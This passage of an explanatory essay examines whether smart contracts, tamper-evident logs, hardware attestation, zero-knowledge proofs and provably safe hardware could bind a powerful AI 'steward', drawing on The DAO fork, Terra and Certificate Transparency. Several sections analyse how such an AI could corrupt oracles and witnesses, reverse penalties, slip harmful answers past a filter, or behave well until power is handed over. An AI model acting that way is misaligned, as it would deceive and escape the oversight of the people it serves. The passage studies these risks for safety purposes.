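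The danger was publicly known. On 27 May three researchers published a call for a moratorium on The DAO. One of them recalled in Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) that they had put it online before finishing it. On 12 June Stephan Tual, of the company whose founders had written most of the code, announced that the newly publicised flaw put no funds at risk. The problem was well known by then, as Hacking, Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016) pointed out, and an audit of Ethereum itself had identified it.

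### From the attack to the fork

On 17 June somebody used the flaw to move about 3.6 million ether, roughly a third of the fund, into a child fund. Rodrigues (2019), in *Law and the Blockchain*, values the loss at about $50 million, while Fortune (2016) reported more than $60 million at the time. The next day someone claiming to be the attacker published an open letter, saying they had "rightfully claimed 3,641,694 ether" by using a feature of the code. Nobody has shown that the letter was genuine, and a footnote in *The DAO*, a hostile account of the affair, dismisses it as probably trolling. Its argument was still hard to answer, because if the code was the whole agreement, the withdrawal complied with it. According to a copy posted to a mailing list (nettime's substance investor, 2016, *Ethereum*), the letter also warned that any intervention would permanently destroy confidence in Ethereum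 and in smart contracts.

The rules of the child fund kept the attacker from withdrawing the ether for about 27 days. Vitalik Buterin, who created Ethereum, used the delay to propose a "soft fork", a stricter set of rules that takes effect if most miners adopt it. Miners would reject any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its children. Buterin (2016), in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*, asked miners to run the new software "if they agree with this path forward". He also advised developers not to put more than about $10 million in one contract, and invited people building tools for formal verification to apply for grants. Meanwhile, a group of friendly hackers used the same flaw to drain the rest of the fund, originally worth about $100 million, before anyone hostile could.

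The soft fork was due on 30 June, but two days earlier Hacking, Distributed (2016) published a way to attack it. An attacker could flood the miners with transactions that ran a long calculation and touched The DAO only at the end. A miner would have to run the whole calculation to discover that a transaction was forbidden, and would earn no fee because the transaction was invalid. The developers dropped the soft fork.

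That left a "hard fork", which makes valid something the old rules forbid. The new software would move all the ether in The DAO and its child DAOs to a recovery contract at block 1,920,000, and investors could reclaim one ether for every 100 tokens. No owner had signed these transfers, and no contract's code had triggered them. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote on behalf of the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit behind the main software, that neither the foundation nor any other single entity could make the decision. The foundation would use a poll weighted by ether holdings to decide whether its software followed the fork by default.

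Holders of only 5.5 per cent of all ether voted. Of that ether, 87 per cent was cast for the fork, and about a quarter of the ether in favour came from one account. A critic of the bailout who urged Ethereum to hold such a vote conceded in *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote* that "deciding how to make a decision is still an exercise of authority".

The fork went ahead on 20 July. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reports that it moved about 12 million ether and that roughly 85 per cent of miners followed it. Node operators who opposed the fork had to start the updated software with a special option. Six days later, *Onward from the Hard Fork* (Buterin, 2016) announced that the foundation would put its resources into the forked chain, which kept the name Ethereum.

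### Who had been enforcing the contract

Nodes that still applied the old rules rejected the fork's first block, just as they would have rejected an invalid block from a thief. In that sense the mechanism never failed, but the people who ran it replaced it. The DAO's rules had held because thousands of operators chose to run software that applied them, and they stopped holding when enough operators switched to software that didn't. The designers had divided enforcement power among miners, node operators, exchanges and the developers who chose the default setting, but they had not abolished it.

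Dividing power like this still makes contracts much harder to reverse. A ruler can cancel a law in an afternoon, but undoing The DAO took five weeks of public argument and split the network in two. Nobody would do that over a disputed payment of $5,000, so small contracts are very safe from this kind of reversal. The protection is weakest when the most is at stake, because only a very large loss gives so many people a reason to act together.

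Fewer people may also make the decision than it appears. Ethpool, a group of miners who shared their earnings, held a vote on the fork and supported it even though 65 per cent of the vote went against doing so. The other large pools had already chosen the fork, and Ethpool's organisers expected blocks on the losing chain to earn nothing. Interfluidity's *A parliament without a parliamentarian* compares a blockchain to a legislature whose members profit by passing whatever they expect their colleagues to pass. In such a system, a few people who shape expectations, such as the developers of the main software, can have far more influence than their share of the computers would give them.

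The legal scholar James Grimmelmann argues in *All Smart Contracts Are Ambiguous* (2019) that a program has a definite meaning only because a community agrees on how machines should interpret its language. The DAO is his most famous example. After 20 July, the same contract code led to different balances on two networks, and the statement that the code set all the terms could not settle which balances were right.

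In July 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that The DAO's tokens were securities, which federal law regulates whatever technology the seller uses. Hinkes notes that a court cannot order code to do anything and has to direct its orders at people it can reach. He thinks that without major legal reform, no code or legal arrangement can wholly prevent lawsuits over what a smart contract does.

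### If one agent ran most of the computers

An agent with most of the mining power could have done real but limited damage to Ethereum in 2016. It could have kept chosen transactions out of the ledger. It could also have paid for something, then published a longer chain without the payment. It could not have spent other people's ether, since nodes belonging to others would have discarded the unsigned transfers. (Ethereum replaced miners in 2022 with participants who deposit ether as security, so the share of deposits now matters instead of the share of computing power.)

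*Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (Hacking, Distributed, 2016) offers some grounds for optimism. The attack that defeated the soft fork works against any majority of miners that excludes transactions because of what they do, so users could punish censors by wasting their computing time. This is a serious threat to miners who run a business and have to pay for electricity. A steward might not care about the cost, and it could avoid the attack by accepting transactions only from approved senders, since it could identify the sender before running a transaction.

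A steward that also controlled most nodes and the main exchanges could do what the Ethereum community did in July 2016 without having to persuade anybody. If the steward violated people's rights, the contract would pay the bond worth 3 to the victims, but the steward could then issue new software that moved it back. The penalty would fall to zero, and the steward would again do better by violating rights than by honouring them. Some people might keep their own nodes running and preserve a ledger on which the victims still owned the bond. But if the steward controlled everything worth buying, the victims could buy nothing with the coins on that ledger.

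Relying on a smart contract therefore also means trusting that the people who run it are independent of one another. Adding more computers helps only if no single party can acquire or outnumber them all, or coerce all their operators.

### The chain that refused the fork

The original chain is still running ten years after the fork, and its supporters draw the opposite lesson from these events. They renamed it Ethereum Classic and published a declaration of independence, in which they accused the foundation of blacklisting transactions, relying on an unrepresentative vote and violating the sanctity of the ledger. They promised that "transactions or ledger history cannot for any reason be reversed or modified". The attacker kept the ether on this chain and reportedly withdrew it within a week of the fork.

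This is a good objection to the view that a majority can always cancel such a commitment. When Hobbes's sovereign repeals a law, the law is gone for everyone. The 85 per cent of miners who released themselves from The DAO's rules did not release the others, who had their own copies of the ledger and the software and could keep the original agreement going if they were determined enough.

It preserved less than the declaration suggests, though. The friendly hackers also had coins on the original chain, and in August 2016 they sent 2.9 million of them to the Poloniex exchange to sell. Poloniex froze 86 per cent of the coins for about three weeks, so holding coins on the ledger did not guarantee that the holder could sell them. The supporters had also allowed themselves to change the software for upgrades. When they capped the currency's total supply in December 2017, someone had to judge that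 a change to monetary policy counted as an upgrade and a refund did not.

The chain also survived partly because larger miners did not attack it. A small network is cheap to dominate. Attackers gained most of its mining power in January 2019 and again in August 2020 and spent the same coins twice, costing their victims about $1.1 million the first time and more than $7 million the second. A steward that wanted to erase a minority ledger would have much greater resources than those attackers, and could also switch off the computers that run it.

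The letter-writer's prediction was also wrong. Fortune describes Ethereum in 2026 as the second-largest cryptocurrency by market value. Most users were apparently content with a network whose operators might break its rules in an emergency, and some probably preferred it. People want promises to bind the other side, but they also want to be able to correct a disastrous mistake. Any mechanism strong enough to hold a steward to good terms would also stop everyone from escaping bad ones.

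### Contracts that somebody can change

Developers often try to keep that ability from the start. Hacking, Distributed's *Posts from June 2016* (2016) includes a post from soon after the attack that argues for building "escape hatches" into smart contracts. In a common design, users deal with a small permanent contract that passes each request to a second contract containing the rules. An administrator who holds a secret upgrade key can switch the first contract to a replacement for the second. Fixing a flaw like The DAO's then takes minutes and doesn't split the network.

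A key that can change a contract's rules also brings back the need to trust whoever holds it, which smart contracts were supposed to remove. An administrator can change his mind, and a thief can steal the key. Some projects let the holders of voting tokens approve changes instead, but Hinkes cites research showing that a small group often owns most of the tokens, which gives it much the same power as a keyholder. In February 2022, one user bought enough Build Finance DAO tokens to win a vote, used it to take control, created more than a billion new tokens and sold off the project's holdings. The attacker needed no bug, because the rules allowed the majority to do all of this. A steward that holds the key or can acquire the votes can likewise end its commitment whenever it chooses.

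### Facts that a contract cannot observe

A much larger collapse in May 2022 involved no flaw like The DAO's. The Terra network issued a currency called UST, designed to be worth one dollar. No dollars backed it, but anyone could exchange one UST for a dollar's worth of a second currency, LUNA, which the software created on demand. If UST slipped to 98 cents, traders could buy it, exchange it and keep the difference, and their purchases would push the price back up.

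The scheme relied on people wanting LUNA. With LUNA at $50, exchanging a million UST creates 20,000 new LUNA, but at one cent it creates 100 million. When holders lost confidence, they rushed to exchange their UST. The new LUNA drove down its price, so each further exchange created even more. About $45 billion of market value disappeared in under a week. The code made the exchanges it specified, but people had relied on UST staying worth a dollar. That depended on what others would pay for it, which no program could control. Even a valid proof that the code was correct would not have protected anyone's savings. Similarly, a steward could make property worthless without changing any entry in the property register.

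A contract cannot look up even a simple fact on its own. Rodrigues gives the example of a contract that pays nine ether if the Dow Jones share index reaches 30,000. If every node looked up the index, some would read it a second later than others, or from a different website, and they would disagree about whether the payment was valid. So the contract names an outside reporter, called an oracle, which puts one figure into a signed transaction for all nodes to use. The nodes can check that the oracle signed the figure, but not whether it is true.

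Most rights depend on facts that are much harder to report than a share index. *Hart contracts, not smart contracts* quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart on a rule about vehicles. The facts about a toy car don't settle whether it counts as a vehicle under the rule, so a person has to decide and take responsibility for the decision. An oracle that reported unlawful evictions or rigged elections would constantly make such decisions, as a judge does, so it would need a judge's independence.

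The bond worth 3 deters the AI only if the oracle reports violations with a probability *r* above two thirds, because the expected penalty has to exceed 2. Contracts can raise *r* by consulting several oracles and accepting the majority's answer, which works well against an opponent who can corrupt one or two of them. With nine oracles, a steward would have to control five, or the cameras, registers and witnesses on which all nine rely. In either case *r* could fall to zero, and the contract would not seize the bond even though it was working correctly.

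## Tamper-evident logs and cryptographic commitments

A steward that controls what the oracles report can keep a contract from ever paying out. People might still want a record that the steward could not secretly rewrite, so that they could prove what it had promised and done. Cryptographers build such records from hash functions, which turn any amount of data into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 gives 256 bits whether the input is one word or a whole library, and changing a single comma gives a completely different hash.

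Since there are far more possible inputs than hashes, some inputs must share a hash. Such a pair is called a collision, and the function is secure only if nobody can find one. The best general method for SHA-256 is to hash about 2^128 inputs and look for a match. A computer hashing a billion billion inputs every second would need about ten trillion years to do this.

### Fixing a text without fixing conduct

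A cryptographic commitment uses a hash to fix a message before anyone else sees it. To commit to a message *m*, a person picks a random string *r* of a set length and publishes

*c* = H(*r* ‖ *m*)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The person later opens the commitment by revealing *r* and *m*, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with *c*. The scheme needs two properties:

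- **Hiding.** Until the person opens it, *c* gives away practically nothing about *m*. The random string matters here. If the message were just "yes" or "no" and there were no *r*, anybody could hash both words and see which one matched.
- **Binding.** The person cannot open *c* as a different message. That would take another pair of strings with the same hash, which is a collision.

No commitment scheme can both hide the message and stop the committer from changing it if both sides have unlimited computing power. If a commitment *c* could have come from two messages, an unlimited committer could find a way to open it as either. If it could have come from only one, an unlimited reader could find that message by trying every possibility. Practical schemes therefore rely on limits to what the other side can compute. A steward probably couldn't carry out 2^128 steps, but it might find a shortcut,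 and nobody has proved that none exists. In 2017, 22 years after the release of SHA-1, an older hash function that much of the internet had relied on, researchers published its first collision.

Suppose the hash function is secure and a steward commits to a charter of rights. The charter is public, so a plain hash is enough. In George Orwell's *Animal Farm*, the pigs secretly add words to the rules on the barn wall, and the other animals decide that they must have misremembered them. A published hash would have exposed the change, but the pigs could still have used their dogs to keep control. A binding commitment fixes the text of the charter but doesn't constrain what the steward does later. A steward that had committed to a charter against arbitrary eviction could evict somebody the next morning, and the charter would still match its hash.

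### A public log of website certificates

Tamper-evident records have had considerable practical success, especially on the web. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it needs evidence that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. Companies called certification authorities supply this evidence by signing certificates, which state that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a particular site. Browsers accept certificates from many authorities, and almost any of them can sign one for any site, so one careless authority endangers even its competitors' customers. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued a certificate for Google's sites, and somebody used it to spy on people in Iran. About seven weeks passed before an Iranian user reported a warning from his browser.

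Certificate Transparency is meant to make such certificates visible much sooner. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes public logs that let anyone look for suspect certificates and check that the log operators are honest. An authority sends each new certificate to a log and gets back a signed timestamp, which is the log operator's promise to include it. Laurie and colleagues wanted browsers eventually to refuse any certificate that is not in a log, which would force authorities to log all their certificates. Chrome has required logging for newly issued certificates since 2018.

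A large log holds far too many certificates for a browser to download. The operator therefore arranges them in a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, by hashing each entry and then hashing the results in pairs until only one hash is left. For a log of eight entries, with h1 as the hash of the first entry, the tree has four levels:

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Entries | h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6, h7, h8 |
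| Pairs | h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2), and likewise h34, h56, h78 |
| Fours | h1234 = H(h12 ‖ h34), and likewise h5678 |
| Root | H(h1234 ‖ h5678) |

The operator signs the root and publishes it. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator has to supply only three hashes, h4, h12 and h5678. The reader then does the following:

1. Hash the third entry to get h3.
2. Combine h3 with h4 to get h34.
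3. Combine h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. Combine h1234 with h5678, and compare the result with the signed root.

If the operator had changed the third entry after signing, h3 and every hash above it would be different. Only a hash collision could hide the change. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of *n* entries needs about log₂ *n* hashes. For a billion entries, that is thirty hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

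The tree also lets readers check that a log has only grown. When this log reaches sixteen entries, its new root is the hash of the old root joined to the root of entries 9 to 16. A reader who kept the old root needs only one more hash to confirm that the first eight entries have not changed.

### Two histories from one log

To help a forger rob a bank's customer, a dishonest log operator could keep two trees. The operator shows the customer a tree that contains a forged certificate for the bank. When the bank searches the log for certificates in its name, the operator shows it a tree without the forgery. Every proof passes in both trees, so neither the customer nor the bank notices anything wrong.

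The operator can avoid detection only if the two readers never compare their roots. If they do, they will find that the operator signed two different roots for a log of the same size, and anyone can check this proof of misconduct. Some logs make the comparison routine with witnesses, independent parties who each remember the last root they saw. A witness signs a new root only after checking that the new log extends the old one, and readers ignore any root that too few witnesses have signed.

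Suppose there are ten witnesses and readers require seven signatures. Two conflicting roots would need fourteen signatures, so at least four witnesses would have to sign both. An honest witness would never do that, so the operator would have to corrupt at least four. If readers required nine signatures, the operator would have to corrupt at least eight, but the log would halt if any two witnesses broke down. As with the computers that ran The DAO, the number of witnesses matters less than whether one party could control or coerce enough of them.

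### How Symantec lost the browsers' trust

In September 2015 Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. The certificate came from Thawte, a brand of Symantec, then one of the largest certification authorities in the world. Symantec said staff had made it for testing, dismissed some of them, and reported 23 such certificates. Google's engineers found more after searching the logs for a few minutes. Symantec looked again and found another 164 for existing sites and 2,458 for unregistered domain names.

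In January 2017, a researcher found more improper certificates in the logs. Later that year, Google and Mozilla announced that Chrome and Firefox would gradually stop accepting Symantec's certificates. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert. In October 2018, Chrome began rejecting the last certificates from Symantec's old system.

The logs supplied the evidence, and parties with power acted on it. The IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, wrote in a draft of the standard that whoever believes a certificate is wrong can "take action as they see fit" (IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021)). Most people could have done little more than complain, but Google made the most popular browser, and an authority can't sell certificates that browsers reject. In terms of the earlier game, the logs raised the chance of discovery *r*, but the browser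 makers imposed the penalty *F*.

The discovery was also easier because Google knew it had not agreed to the certificate for google.com. The log recorded that someone had issued the certificate, but not whether Google had agreed to it. A log of evictions would likewise need tenants who could read it and who knew what had happened to them. Even the completeness of the log depends on power, because authorities log their certificates only if browsers will reject unlogged ones, and nobody could force a steward to log what it wanted to keep secret.

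The speed of the penalty is less encouraging. DigiNotar was small, and within a month of the Iranian user's report, browsers had stopped trusting it and it was bankrupt. Browsers continued to trust Symantec in part for three years after the first discovery, largely because so many websites depended on it that an immediate ban would have broken much of the web. People would depend on a steward for nearly everything, so they would find it even harder to punish.

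### Attestation, or a signature from the chip

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes a ledger of dealings between AI agents in which each signed record includes the hash of the one before, so that nobody can remove or alter an entry undetected. The ledger doesn't show whether an entry was true when it was recorded, however. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of how the two fields might help each other, point out that a record of a certain model giving an answer doesn't prove that the model gave it. Whoever runs the computer may have used a cheaper model or typed the answer themselves. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, cite developers who impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain.

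Attestation is the less demanding of the two main remedies. Many modern processors can run a program in a protected region, called an enclave, that even the machine's operating system cannot read or change. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains how a remote user can check what is inside. The chip computes a hash of the program in the enclave and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The user checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one. The signed statement also includes a fresh random number from the user, so the operator cannot reuse an old statement.

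This works for large models now. Allen and colleagues report that running a language model with eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, also called weights) in this way on Nvidia's chips takes under 7 per cent longer, and that a model with 70 billion takes almost no longer. If the user knows the right hash, and the hash covers the weights as well as the software, he can be fairly confident about which model answered him.

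He must trust the manufacturer, because nothing in the design stops it from signing a false statement for a fake device. He must also trust whoever guards the building, because people with physical access to the machines have defeated attestation hardware. A steward that ran the chip factories and data centres would control both the manufacturer and the guards.

Even an honest attestation identifies a program without showing that it is safe. If the code is secret, according to *Attestable Audit* (2026), a user learns only that "something with this digest is running", where the digest is a hash of the code. The proposed remedy is to run an automatic audit of the secret code inside another enclave, which then signs the findings together with the code's hash. Users learn what the audit found without seeing the code. Allen and colleagues describe a version in which a language model does the auditing,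 and they leave open how well it would handle code written to fool it.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) applies attestation to a narrower claim. A developer keeps an agent private but puts a publicly available safety filter in the enclave, and users can verify that the filter ran when the agent produced its answer. This helps against a developer who advertises a filter and then switches it off to save money, but it would do little against an agent that can word a harmful answer to get past the filter.

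### Proofs that a computation took place

The other remedy needs no trusted chip. In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A model's owner first publishes a commitment to the weights, Com(θ). For an input *x*, the owner computes the answer *y* = f_θ(*x*), where f_θ is the model with weights θ, and attaches a short proof that this equation holds for the committed weights. Anyone can check the proof much faster than they could repeat the computation, without seeing the weights.

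A verifier can use a short proof to check billions of multiplications. In outline, the prover's software translates the whole computation into equations between polynomials, which hold only if every step was correct. Two different polynomials of degree *d* or less can agree at no more than *d* points. If the degree is a million and the verifier tests one point chosen at random from 2^128, a false equation passes with a probability of less than one in 10^32. The prover has to commit to its polynomials before learning which point the verifier will test, because otherwise it could choose ones that agree there. The proof therefore depends on the binding property of commitments.

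These proofs require an enormous amount of extra computation from the prover. Allen and colleagues cite an older benchmark in which a powerful server took about a minute to produce a proof for a network with 18 million parameters. Specialised methods have since done much better. The 2024 zkLLM paper reports proving a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes. If each answer needed one such proof, a service giving a million answers a day would need thousands of such machines running around the clock. The leading models are thought to be many times larger, and Allen and colleagues judge that proofs for them still take several orders of magnitude too much computation. The proofs also usually require the model to use rounded numbers, so its answers can differ slightly from the ordinary version's.

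A method that requires less computation has the prover commit to every intermediate value in the network, and the verifier then checks a few randomly chosen paths through it.

| Method | Extra cost for the prover | What could still deceive the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Under 7 per cent for an eight-billion-parameter model | A dishonest manufacturer, or someone with access to the machine |
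| Zero-knowledge proof | Minutes for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model | A flaw in the cryptography or in the software that checks the proof |
| Random checks of the network | Milliseconds | A prover who invents the intermediate values |

The random checks are good at catching a company that quietly substitutes a cheaper model, which is the fraud customers have most reason to expect today. They offer no firm guarantee against an opponent that fabricates everything. Zero-knowledge proofs protect much better against such an opponent. The computation they require would hardly matter to a steward, which could presumably get the machines and might well invent faster methods. A more lasting problem would be that the proofs don't cover everything.

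### Certificates for single actions

In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes attaching a proof to each important action an agent takes. This resembles the proof-carrying code used with packet filters, but each proof covers a single action, and the agent can be built in any way. Someone writes the policy as a logical formula, and a compiler turns it into polynomials that equal zero when the policy is satisfied and are positive otherwise. An equation *a* = *b* becomes (*a* − *b*)². "And" becomes addition, because a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is zero if any factor is.

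For example, a company might let an agent pay only supplier 17 or supplier 42, and only the exact amount of the invoice. With *s* for the supplier, *p* for the payment and *t* for the invoice total, the policy becomes

(*s* − 17)² × (*s* − 42)² + (*p* − *t*)² = 0

A payment of $900 to supplier 42 on a $900 invoice gives zero. Sending the $900 to supplier 43 gives 676, and paying supplier 42 $950 gives 2,500, so the agent could not produce a valid proof for either payment.

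The certificate names the policy and the action, and includes the public facts the verifier needs, the proof system's settings and the proof. The agent can keep other facts private, such as the rest of the supplier's account. The receiving system, perhaps the company's bank, checks the certificate and rejects the action if the check fails. Unlike a log, this check stops a bad payment before it happens. Gabbay's paper is a short proposal that works out the mathematics but leaves much of the engineering to be done, including measuring the resources it would need.

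Gabbay adds that a certificate doesn't show that the policy was wise or that the compiler translated it correctly. The policy above would approve a fraudulent invoice from supplier 17. The bank also has to be able to refuse payment. Some researchers want to build the power to refuse into hardware, but in this proposal it belongs to whoever controls the receiving system, and an agent strong enough to take the money anyway would not need a certificate.

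### The agent in front of you

Allen and colleagues point out that a zero-knowledge proof can show that a fixed file of code has a safety property, but not that the agent you are dealing with is running that file. Similarly, a landlord could show a valid gas safety certificate for one flat and let out another.

A proof of a particular run comes closer. In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a commitment to an agent's program as the agent's identity, and have the agent prove that it is running that program. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) instead combines an attestation with a proof. The attestation includes the commitment on which the proof depends, and the proof includes a hash of the attestation, so nobody can pair either one with a substitute for the other.

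Zhou objects that a commitment to an agent's program doesn't cover what the agent acquires later. Suppose an authority certifies an agent to write and test code, and the agent then installs a web browser from a public marketplace. Its program is unchanged and its identity can still be verified, but it can now do things that nobody approved. Zhou proposes adding a hash of the agent's full list of tools to its certificate and refusing it access whenever its current list no longer matches the hash. That would work for listed tools, but a list of software would not include people whom a steward had persuaded or hired to act for it.

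Selective disclosure is harder to rule out. Grigor and colleagues assume that an agent's host can suppress any output it dislikes. The host could ask a model the same question ten times and publish only the most convenient answer, with a valid proof. Requiring the host to commit to each question in a public log beforehand would expose the other nine attempts, but only if people could stop it from asking questions outside the log.

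### What evidence is worth, and when

As the earlier game showed, even certain detection would not deter a steward that nobody could punish. Shared evidence has sometimes brought down governments, because soldiers and officials may refuse to obey once they see that others will refuse too, but a steward might not need soldiers or officials. Allen and colleagues similarly argue that when no one can reverse an agent's transactions, a bad reputation comes only after the harm.

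The best reply is that detection can matter early, before any AI is beyond control. At that stage, the parties most likely to cheat are companies and governments, and others can still punish them. Attestation could show that a company was secretly running a model other than the one inspectors had approved. A log of training runs and software updates could help investigators identify who had altered a model to serve a small group. Regulators, courts and rival companies could act on such evidence, much as the browser makers did, which could affect who builds a steward and with what aims.

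Early evidence could also inform the decision to hand over power. In the harshest version of the earlier game, humans needed to be more than 98 per cent confident that the AI would honour their rights. Suppose they start at 90 per cent, and that people reading the logs would have a 20 per cent chance each month of catching a dishonest AI. If they catch nothing in twelve months, their confidence should rise to about 99 per cent, which is enough. But a dishonest AI that knew about the logs could behave well until the handover. A clean year would then be equally likely from an honest AI and a dishonest one, so their confidence should stay at 90 per cent.

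Evidence of tampering is most valuable against cheats who have to act soon, and while people can still do without whoever they catch. Websites that used Symantec's certificates had time to replace them, and other authorities were willing to supply new ones. A country that already relied on one superintelligence to run its electricity, food supply and courts could have equally good evidence of a breach, but it would have no replacement for the system.

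## Proposals to build provable limits into hardware and AI systems

Evidence of a breach is of little use if nobody can act on it, so some researchers want to build machines that cannot commit one. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed the most ambitious plan of this kind. Every dangerous machine would act only after a checker in its hardware had accepted a proof that the action was allowed. Without such a proof, a drone would not take off and a data centre's chips would not run a program. Tegmark and Omohundro write that such machines would comply "not by fear of sanctions from a court" but because a breach would be physically impossible. If they are right, a steward could be bound even though no court could punish it.

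### The parts, and one order for DNA

The plan has four main parts:

- **Proof-carrying code** works as it did for packet filters, but Tegmark and Omohundro extend it to whole AI systems and let AI find the proofs.
- **A provable contract** is a formal rule that secure hardware checks before a physical action. It resembles a smart contract, except that it controls motors and chips as well as payments.
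- **Provably compliant hardware** is a device that can act only as its provable contract allows.
- **A provable meta-contract** is a rule about making or changing other contracts. It might set a voting procedure, or require every contract to obey local law. At the highest level it might encode basic human values.

Laboratories already use machines that build DNA to order, and Tegmark and Omohundro want to stop terrorists from using them to make a virus. Suppose a laboratory wants twenty pieces of DNA, each at least 100 letters long. The synthesiser's contract forbids any set of pieces that someone could join end to end to make a listed virus. Tegmark and Omohundro leave the details open, but the order might go like this:

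1. The laboratory's design program runs on a data-centre chip, which has already checked a proof that the program obeys the chip's own contract.
2. The program produces the twenty sequences, with a proof that they satisfy the synthesiser's contract.
3. The laboratory signs the order with a key that shows it has a licence.
4. A secure chip in the synthesiser checks the signature, the proof, and whether its list of viruses is the current one.
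5. If everything passes, the chip switches on the pumps. If anything fails, they get no power.
6. If somebody opens the casing, sensors make the chip erase its keys, and the machine can accept no more orders.

Adding a virus to the list changes the contract, so the meta-contract applies. It might require signatures from five of seven national health agencies.

### Why a simple checker could restrain a brilliant AI

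Twenty pieces can go together in about 2.4 billion billion orders, far too many for a small chip to try. But suppose the virus's genome contains a particular stretch of 200 letters. The joins between pieces are at least 100 letters apart, so at most two can fall inside that stretch, dividing it into at most three parts. One piece would therefore have to supply at least 67 of its letters in a row. If no piece contains even 50 letters in a row from the stretch, no order can produce the virus. The chip can check for such runs by reading through the pieces once.

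This argument takes some thought to find but very little to check, and the same is true of formal proofs in general. If each step offers ten choices, there are 10^100 candidate proofs of 100 steps, but a checker has to process only the one it receives. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for Metamath, a system that can express almost all of mathematics. The checker is 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof.

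AI can also make the search much shorter by dividing a proof into parts. A proof that requires 40 yes-or-no choices is one of about a trillion candidates. If the proof splits into two independent halves of 20 choices each, the AI has to search only about two million candidates.

A more intelligent AI will find more proofs, but it will never find a valid proof of a false statement. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore let AI write the code and the proofs, but not the checker. People would have to understand only the checker and the specification. The mathematical claim about proofs is right, but the soundness bugs of 2026 show that real checkers can accept invalid ones.

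A specification can also leave out a way to cause the harm it is meant to prevent. The contract covered only whole pieces of DNA joined end to end. A laboratory might still be able to make the virus by cutting the twenty pieces into shorter ones with enzymes before joining them, and the proof would remain valid.

Tegmark and Omohundro go on to argue that proof is the only path to safety. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it holds in every model of them. Since a computer has finitely many states, they reason, a safety property that has no proof can be violated, and a powerful AI may find out how. For a finite machine, one could prove any true safety property by listing every state the machine can reach. But even 1,000 bits of memory have about 10^301 states, so some true properties may have no proof short enough to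 write down. Failing to find a proof therefore doesn't show that a system is dangerous. The plan would reject the system anyway, which is reasonable if the risk is extinction but wasteful for ordinary software.

They would mostly avoid deploying neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Networks would learn how to do a task, and AI would then rewrite what they had learned as ordinary code with a proof. They concede that a network might need roughly human-level intelligence to rewrite its own knowledge this way, by which time it could be too late. Alternatively, another AI could examine the network's internal workings. Either way, somebody must train the network on powerful chips before any proof about it exists. A rule that such chips run only proven code would need an exception for training, or a proof that a network in training can't affect anything outside the machine.

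### Guarantees that depend on a model

A year later, Tegmark and Omohundro joined fifteen other researchers, including the prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, in describing a broader family of methods. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from three components:

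- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof that the AI satisfies the specification within the model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

Each component can be weak or strong. A world model might be a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, or a set of equations that someone has proved consistent with the laws of physics. A verifier might only run tests, or it might produce a proof short enough for a person to read. Dalrymple and colleagues think that advanced AI will need the stronger versions, because testers can miss a fault that an adversary later finds.

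The resulting guarantee covers the model, and it covers the world only as far as the model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the difference. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy that is safe in the model will be safe in the world for *n* steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)^*n*

If a step is one day and ε is one in a thousand, the formula guarantees only a 69 per cent chance of safety over a year and less than 3 per cent over ten years. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed chance is 99.6 per cent over ten years and about 90 per cent over three centuries. A steward that ran a civilisation would therefore need an extraordinarily good model.

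The AI's own choices may also make ε larger. An engineer might estimate ε from ordinary conditions, but an AI that searches millions of plans for the one that scores best in the model is likely to find places where the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar problem with specifications, where a measurable stand-in for harm may match people's judgement well until a powerful system starts optimising for it.

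People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a readable model that predicted human behaviour accurately would amount to a human-level AI. They suggest listing a range of things that each person might do and proving that the AI is safe whichever the person chooses. This could work for a pedestrian who may or may not step off the kerb. It would be much harder for an AI that gives advice to a billion people, since very little advice is safe whatever its readers do with it.

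They also suggest practical safeguards. The system could watch for signs that its model is wrong and hand control to a simpler backup, as a self-driving car might pull over. Each approval could expire after a fixed period, which keeps *n* small. With ε at one in a thousand, the formula gives 99.3 per cent for a week. Such limits would help a lot as long as people can still refuse to renew the approval.

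### What has happened since

AI has become much better at writing verified code. In his November talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that AI's success rate at proving that given code matched a given specification rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. He also reported results for a harder task, which he calls vericoding, where the AI writes both the code and the proof from a specification alone.

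| Language | Success at vericoding, 2025 |
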